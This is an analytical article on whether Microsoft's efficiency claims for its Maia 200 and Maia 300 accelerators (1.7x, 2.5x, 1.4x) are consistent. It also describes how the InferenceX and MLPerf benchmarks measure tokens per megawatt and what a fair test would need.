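Microsoft's efficiency claims contradict each other if they all describe the same GPUs doing the same work. Microsoft says Maia 200 is 1.7 times as efficient as leading GPUs, and Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200. Together, those figures would make Maia 300 4.25 times as efficient as leading GPUs, but Microsoft claims 1.4 times, a 40% lead. The gains most likely come from different kinds of work, though a newer GPU in the 40% comparison would also explain much of the gap. Outside tests can't settle the question yet, because InferenceX, a public benchmark that reports tokens per megawatt, listed no Maia results in late September 2026.

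### The threefold gap

The calculation is short:

1.7 × 2.5 = 4.25

4.25 / 1.4 ≈ 3.0

Microsoft says Maia 200 produces 70% more tokens per megawatt than the GPUs it was compared with. For a difference in GPUs alone to reconcile this with the 40% claim, the GPUs behind the 40% claim would have to produce three times as many tokens per megawatt as those behind the 70% claim. If both claims refer to the same GPU, the 40% claim implies that Maia 200 produces only 56% as many tokens per megawatt as that GPU (1.4/2.5), which contradicts the 70% claim.

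The size of the gap depends on the figures used in the chain, and both 1.7 and 2.5 have alternatives. Microsoft's August paper reported that Maia 200 used 15% less energy than any other accelerator in the fleet, which makes it 1.18 times as efficient. The hardware ratings support a performance per watt for Maia 300 of about 1.8 times Maia 200's in decode and 0.97 times in prefill, with 2.5 times as a best case.

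| Maia 200's lead over GPUs | Maia 300's gain over Maia 200 | Implied lead of Maia 300 over GPUs | Implied lead divided by the claimed 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 | 1.8 (decode) | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 | 0.97 (prefill) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.18 | 2.5 | 2.95 | 2.1 |
| 1.18 | 1.8 (decode) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.18 | 0.97 (prefill) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

In the last row the gap disappears, and Microsoft's 40% is higher than the chain predicts. A mixture of decode and prefill can match Microsoft's figure. If 40% of Maia 200's energy goes on decode and the rest on prefill, Maia 300's gain is 1.19, and 1.18 × 1.19 = 1.4. The ratings-based gains assume that a Maia 200 rack draws 60 kilowatts. A published power figure would change them, but a moderate change would only alter the mixture needed.

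### A newer GPU as the baseline

Microsoft may have compared Maia 200 with Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Maia 300 with Blackwell's successor, Rubin. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, put Rubin's output per megawatt at about twice that of a GB300 Blackwell rack at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and at about four times near 200.

A threefold difference therefore fits a service that replies at between 100 and 200 tokens per second. The targets in Microsoft's August paper are slower, at 33 to 50 tokens per second. At those speeds, the change from GB300 to Rubin explains a factor of two and leaves a factor of about 1.5 unexplained. A change from Hopper to Blackwell could explain the whole difference, since Nvidia claims up to 25 times the performance per watt for that step. But Hopper was two generations behind Rubin by October 2026, so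 it would be hard to call it "leading".

Rubin works better as an explanation if Maia 200's lead over GB300 is the August paper's 1.18:

1.18 × 2.5 / 2 ≈ 1.5

That is close to Microsoft's 1.4, so the 40% claim has two consistent explanations. The GPU could be GB300 if the work mixes prefill and decode, or Rubin if Maia 300 achieves its full 2.5-fold gain.

If Maia 300 is 40% ahead of Rubin, it would be about 2.8 times as efficient as GB300 at ordinary speeds, but it has only 2.5 times GB300's bandwidth per kilowatt. To make up the difference, it would have to waste less of its bandwidth than GB300 or read fewer bytes for each token. GB300 is therefore still the more likely baseline. Both accounts also rest on the assumption that the 1.7 figure comes from work that suits Maia 200 unusually well.

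### Other ways to close the gap

Microsoft reported the 1.7 figure for features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork. If those features mostly process long prompts, as meeting summaries do, Maia 300 should be hardly more efficient than Maia 200 for them. Maia 300's lead over the same GPUs would then be about 1.6, and most of the contradiction would disappear. The 2.5 figure would still be true of chats with long answers, but it wouldn't belong in the same calculation as the 1.7.

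Reply speed could have a similar effect. Rubin's lead over GB300 doubles between 100 and 200 tokens per second on the same model with the same prompts, so Maia's lead could also differ a good deal between a slow office feature and a fast coding assistant. These products also differ in prompt length, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from that of the workload.

Whether Microsoft counted chip power or rack power matters less, as long as it used the same measure for both sides of each comparison. Accelerators take about 57% of a Maia 300 rack's power. If each GPU in a GB300 rack draws 1.4 kilowatts, the GPUs take about 72% of a 140-kilowatt rack. Switching from chip power to rack power then multiplies Maia 300's lead by 0.57/0.72, or about 0.8. If Microsoft used chip power for the 1.7 and the 2.5 but rack power for the 1.4, the gap would shrink from 3.0 to 2.4.

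The fact that the 1.7 describes running hardware while the 1.4 is a projection does little to reconcile the figures. The 2.5 is also a projection for Maia 300, so caution about the chip's performance should have lowered both projections. Microsoft may, however, have allowed for better GPU software by 2027, and such gains can be large when a model is new. The article list in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* includes a case where AMD's MI355X reached 7.7 times its initial throughput on the Kimi K2.5 model within 25 days. A threefold gain is less likely on models that engineers have already spent a year tuning.

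### How InferenceX works

SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark as InferenceMAX and later renamed it. Its code is open source, and tests run continuously as the software changes. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous testing as a move away from benchmarks that capture performance at one moment, and says the tests run across hundreds of chips.

The tests use models that anyone can download, from a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion weights to Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. In the simpler tests, every request has a fixed length, such as a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000. A newer test, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of coding assistants, including the pauses while the assistant uses other tools. Its median prompt is 140,000 tokens long. Up to 99.2% of a typical prompt repeats material the system has already processed. A system with too little room to save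 the earlier results has to do far more work.

InferenceX tests each system at many settings and reports the best results as a curve of throughput against reply speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt*, InferenceX's figure for reserved power includes cooling and losses in power delivery. Because the figure comes from a capacity model, not a meter, two racks with the same reserved power may use different amounts of electricity.

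Some results also include energy readings taken from the accelerators during the run. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* says that these cover the chips alone and shouldn't be treated as equivalent to figures based on reserved power. If the readings are invalid or it is unclear what they cover, InferenceX omits the energy figure. SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* describes PowerX, a project meant to extend the benchmark from rated power towards measured draw.

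Chip makers can take part by supplying results or tuned software. By August, Nvidia had committed to submitting Rubin results that others could verify, and AMD had committed to submitting its MI455X. SemiAnalysis also names Microsoft's Azure among the large buyers of computing that have reproduced, validated or supported the benchmark.

### MLPerf and its power option

MLPerf Inference is an older programme run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies test their own systems and submit the results in periodic rounds, and other participants review them before publication. In the "closed" division, everyone must run the same reference models and stay within a set margin of their accuracy, so companies can't gain speed by compressing a model until its answers deteriorate.

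Some MLPerf tests supply all the requests at once and measure only throughput. Others send requests at random intervals and limit the response time. One test of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model allows 40 milliseconds per token, or 25 tokens per second for each user. A fixed limit makes results easy to compare at that speed, but gives less information about other speeds than a full InferenceX curve.

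MLPerf participants may also submit power results, for which an external meter records the electricity that the whole system draws during the test. The meter doesn't cover the building's cooling plant. For Maia, these results would show how much electricity a rack uses, which InferenceX's capacity model leaves open. InferenceX's method would show how many racks fit within a site's supply.

### How far the results move

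Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with Blackwell in July, using Rubin data from CoreWeave, a cloud company that had tested a pre-production rack, and July 2026 Blackwell data from InferenceX. All the systems ran DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token replies.

| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's lead over GB300 with July 2026 software | Rubin's lead over GB200 with 2025 software |
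| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 100 | About 2 | Starts under 3 |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 | About 10 |
| 200 | About 4 | About 6 |
| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 can't reach this speed |
| 350 | GB300 can't reach this speed | GB200 can't reach this speed |

Nvidia's advertised tenfold gain is accurate at 150 tokens per second against the 2025 baseline, but a buyer choosing between Rubin and GB300 in 2026 would see a much smaller difference at most speeds. The 5.4-fold gain at 300 tokens per second is also a poor guide, because GB300 is at the very end of its range at that speed and can serve very few users.

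Rubin's output per megawatt falls quickly at high reply speeds. It produces 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second for each user, and 70,703 at 350. Replying 17% faster cuts output by 27% and raises the energy for each output token from 10.4 joules to 14.1. If the curve keeps the same slope nearby, an 18% difference in reply speed is enough to change output per megawatt by 40%. Testing two identical racks at reply speeds 18% apart could therefore give the slower one Microsoft's whole advertised lead.

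The effect is much larger over a wider range. In one GPU configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, throughput per GPU fell from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200 as the speed for each user rose from 25 to 260 tokens per second. InferenceX assigns a fixed amount of reserved power to each GPU, so tokens per megawatt also fell about thirtyfold.

The results also depend on which tokens and GPUs are counted. CoreWeave counted only reply tokens but included the power of the GPUs that process prompts. InferenceX normally divides reply tokens by the power of only the GPUs that generate replies, so Ibarra and colleagues had to convert its data before making the comparison. If a third of the GPUs handle prompts, InferenceX's usual method gives a figure 1.5 times as high as CoreWeave's method for the same rack. Counting prompt tokens too would multiply the result by nine, since each request has 8,000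 prompt tokens for every 1,000 reply tokens.

Rubin's lead over GB300 is far larger on AgentX. NVIDIA ran that test itself with the DeepSeek V4-Pro model and found up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user, a result SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed. ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that NVIDIA showed gains rising from 10 times to as much as 30 times as replies got faster. In the July comparison, Rubin's lead near the same speed was two to four times. The lead between the same two generations of hardware can therefore change about tenfold with a different model and longer prompts, so a threefold difference between Microsoft's claims doesn't require an error in either.

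### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

In late September, before the Maia 300 launch, SemiAnalysis's index had pages for nine chips, all from Nvidia or AMD, and no entry for Maia or Amazon's Trainium. But it listed an article comparing OpenAI's Jalapeño chip with Rubin on throughput per megawatt, and another on Google's TPU.

Google's TPU is the closest public parallel to Maia. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first third-party InferenceX results for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. They compared it with two Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and the B300, on a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in FP8. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip, about 5% more than either GPU.

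At that speed, Ironwood's performance per dollar was 50% higher than the B200's and 96% higher than the B300's. The two GPUs were almost equally fast, but the B300 costs more to run. "Blackwell" would therefore have been too vague a baseline for Ironwood, and "leading GPU-based systems" is even vaguer.

The result also depended on the number format and the setup. Ironwood has no fast FP4 arithmetic, and the Nvidia GPUs kept their lead when they could use FP4. Over the middle of the range, a GB300 rack that ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs was about 30% ahead, per dollar, of TPUs that ran both phases on the same chips. Maia 300 supports four-bit formats and separates the two phases, so it shouldn't have the same handicaps. But the TPU results show that a chip can lead or trail the same generation of GPUs depending on which features the testers turn on.

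Google has entered several generations of TPU in MLPerf, and Microsoft has entered Azure machines with Nvidia GPUs. No round through 2025 included Maia or Trainium. Maia 200 launched only in January 2026, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has entered it since.

### What a test of the 40% would have to fix

A test of Microsoft's claim would need a Maia 300 rack and at least one named GPU rack, both run under the same conditions. The settings below would be suitable.

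| Condition | Suitable setting |
| --- | --- |
| GPU baseline | GB300 and Vera Rubin, reported separately, with current software |
| Model | A large public model, such as Kimi K3 |
| Number format | Each system's best format that passes the same accuracy test |
| Requests | One set with short prompts and long replies, one with long prompts, and AgentX |
| Reply speed | At least 33, 50 and 100 tokens per second for each user, with the same limit on the wait for the first token |
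| Tokens counted | Reply tokens, with prompt tokens and reused tokens listed separately |
| Power | Metered rack power and reserved site power, both including prefill, decode and network equipment |

Testers need to take particular care with the weight format because it could produce most of a 40% lead on identical hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,488 gigabytes in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight including the scale factors. Rubin can also store weights as three-bit codes that index a small table of values, which take up 1,094 gigabytes in total. With few users, when reading weights takes up most of the time, a chip using the smaller format could be up to 36% faster than an identical chip using MXFP4. Maia 300's formats below three bits could give it a similar advantage. If each system uses its best format, the comparison is fair only if the testers also check the answers.

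Both racks also need equally thorough tuning. Each company's engineers know their own chips best, so Microsoft and Nvidia should each be able to submit their own settings. Because InferenceX's code is open, the other company could inspect those settings and rerun the test with them. Microsoft could already run the GPU half of such a test, and could run the Maia half once it has working racks.

Adding a Maia 200 rack to the test would resolve the threefold gap. If every system does the same work at the same speed, and power is counted the same way, Maia 300's lead over a GPU has to equal Maia 200's lead multiplied by the gain from Maia 200 to Maia 300. The test would show which of the three published figures changes most under those conditions.
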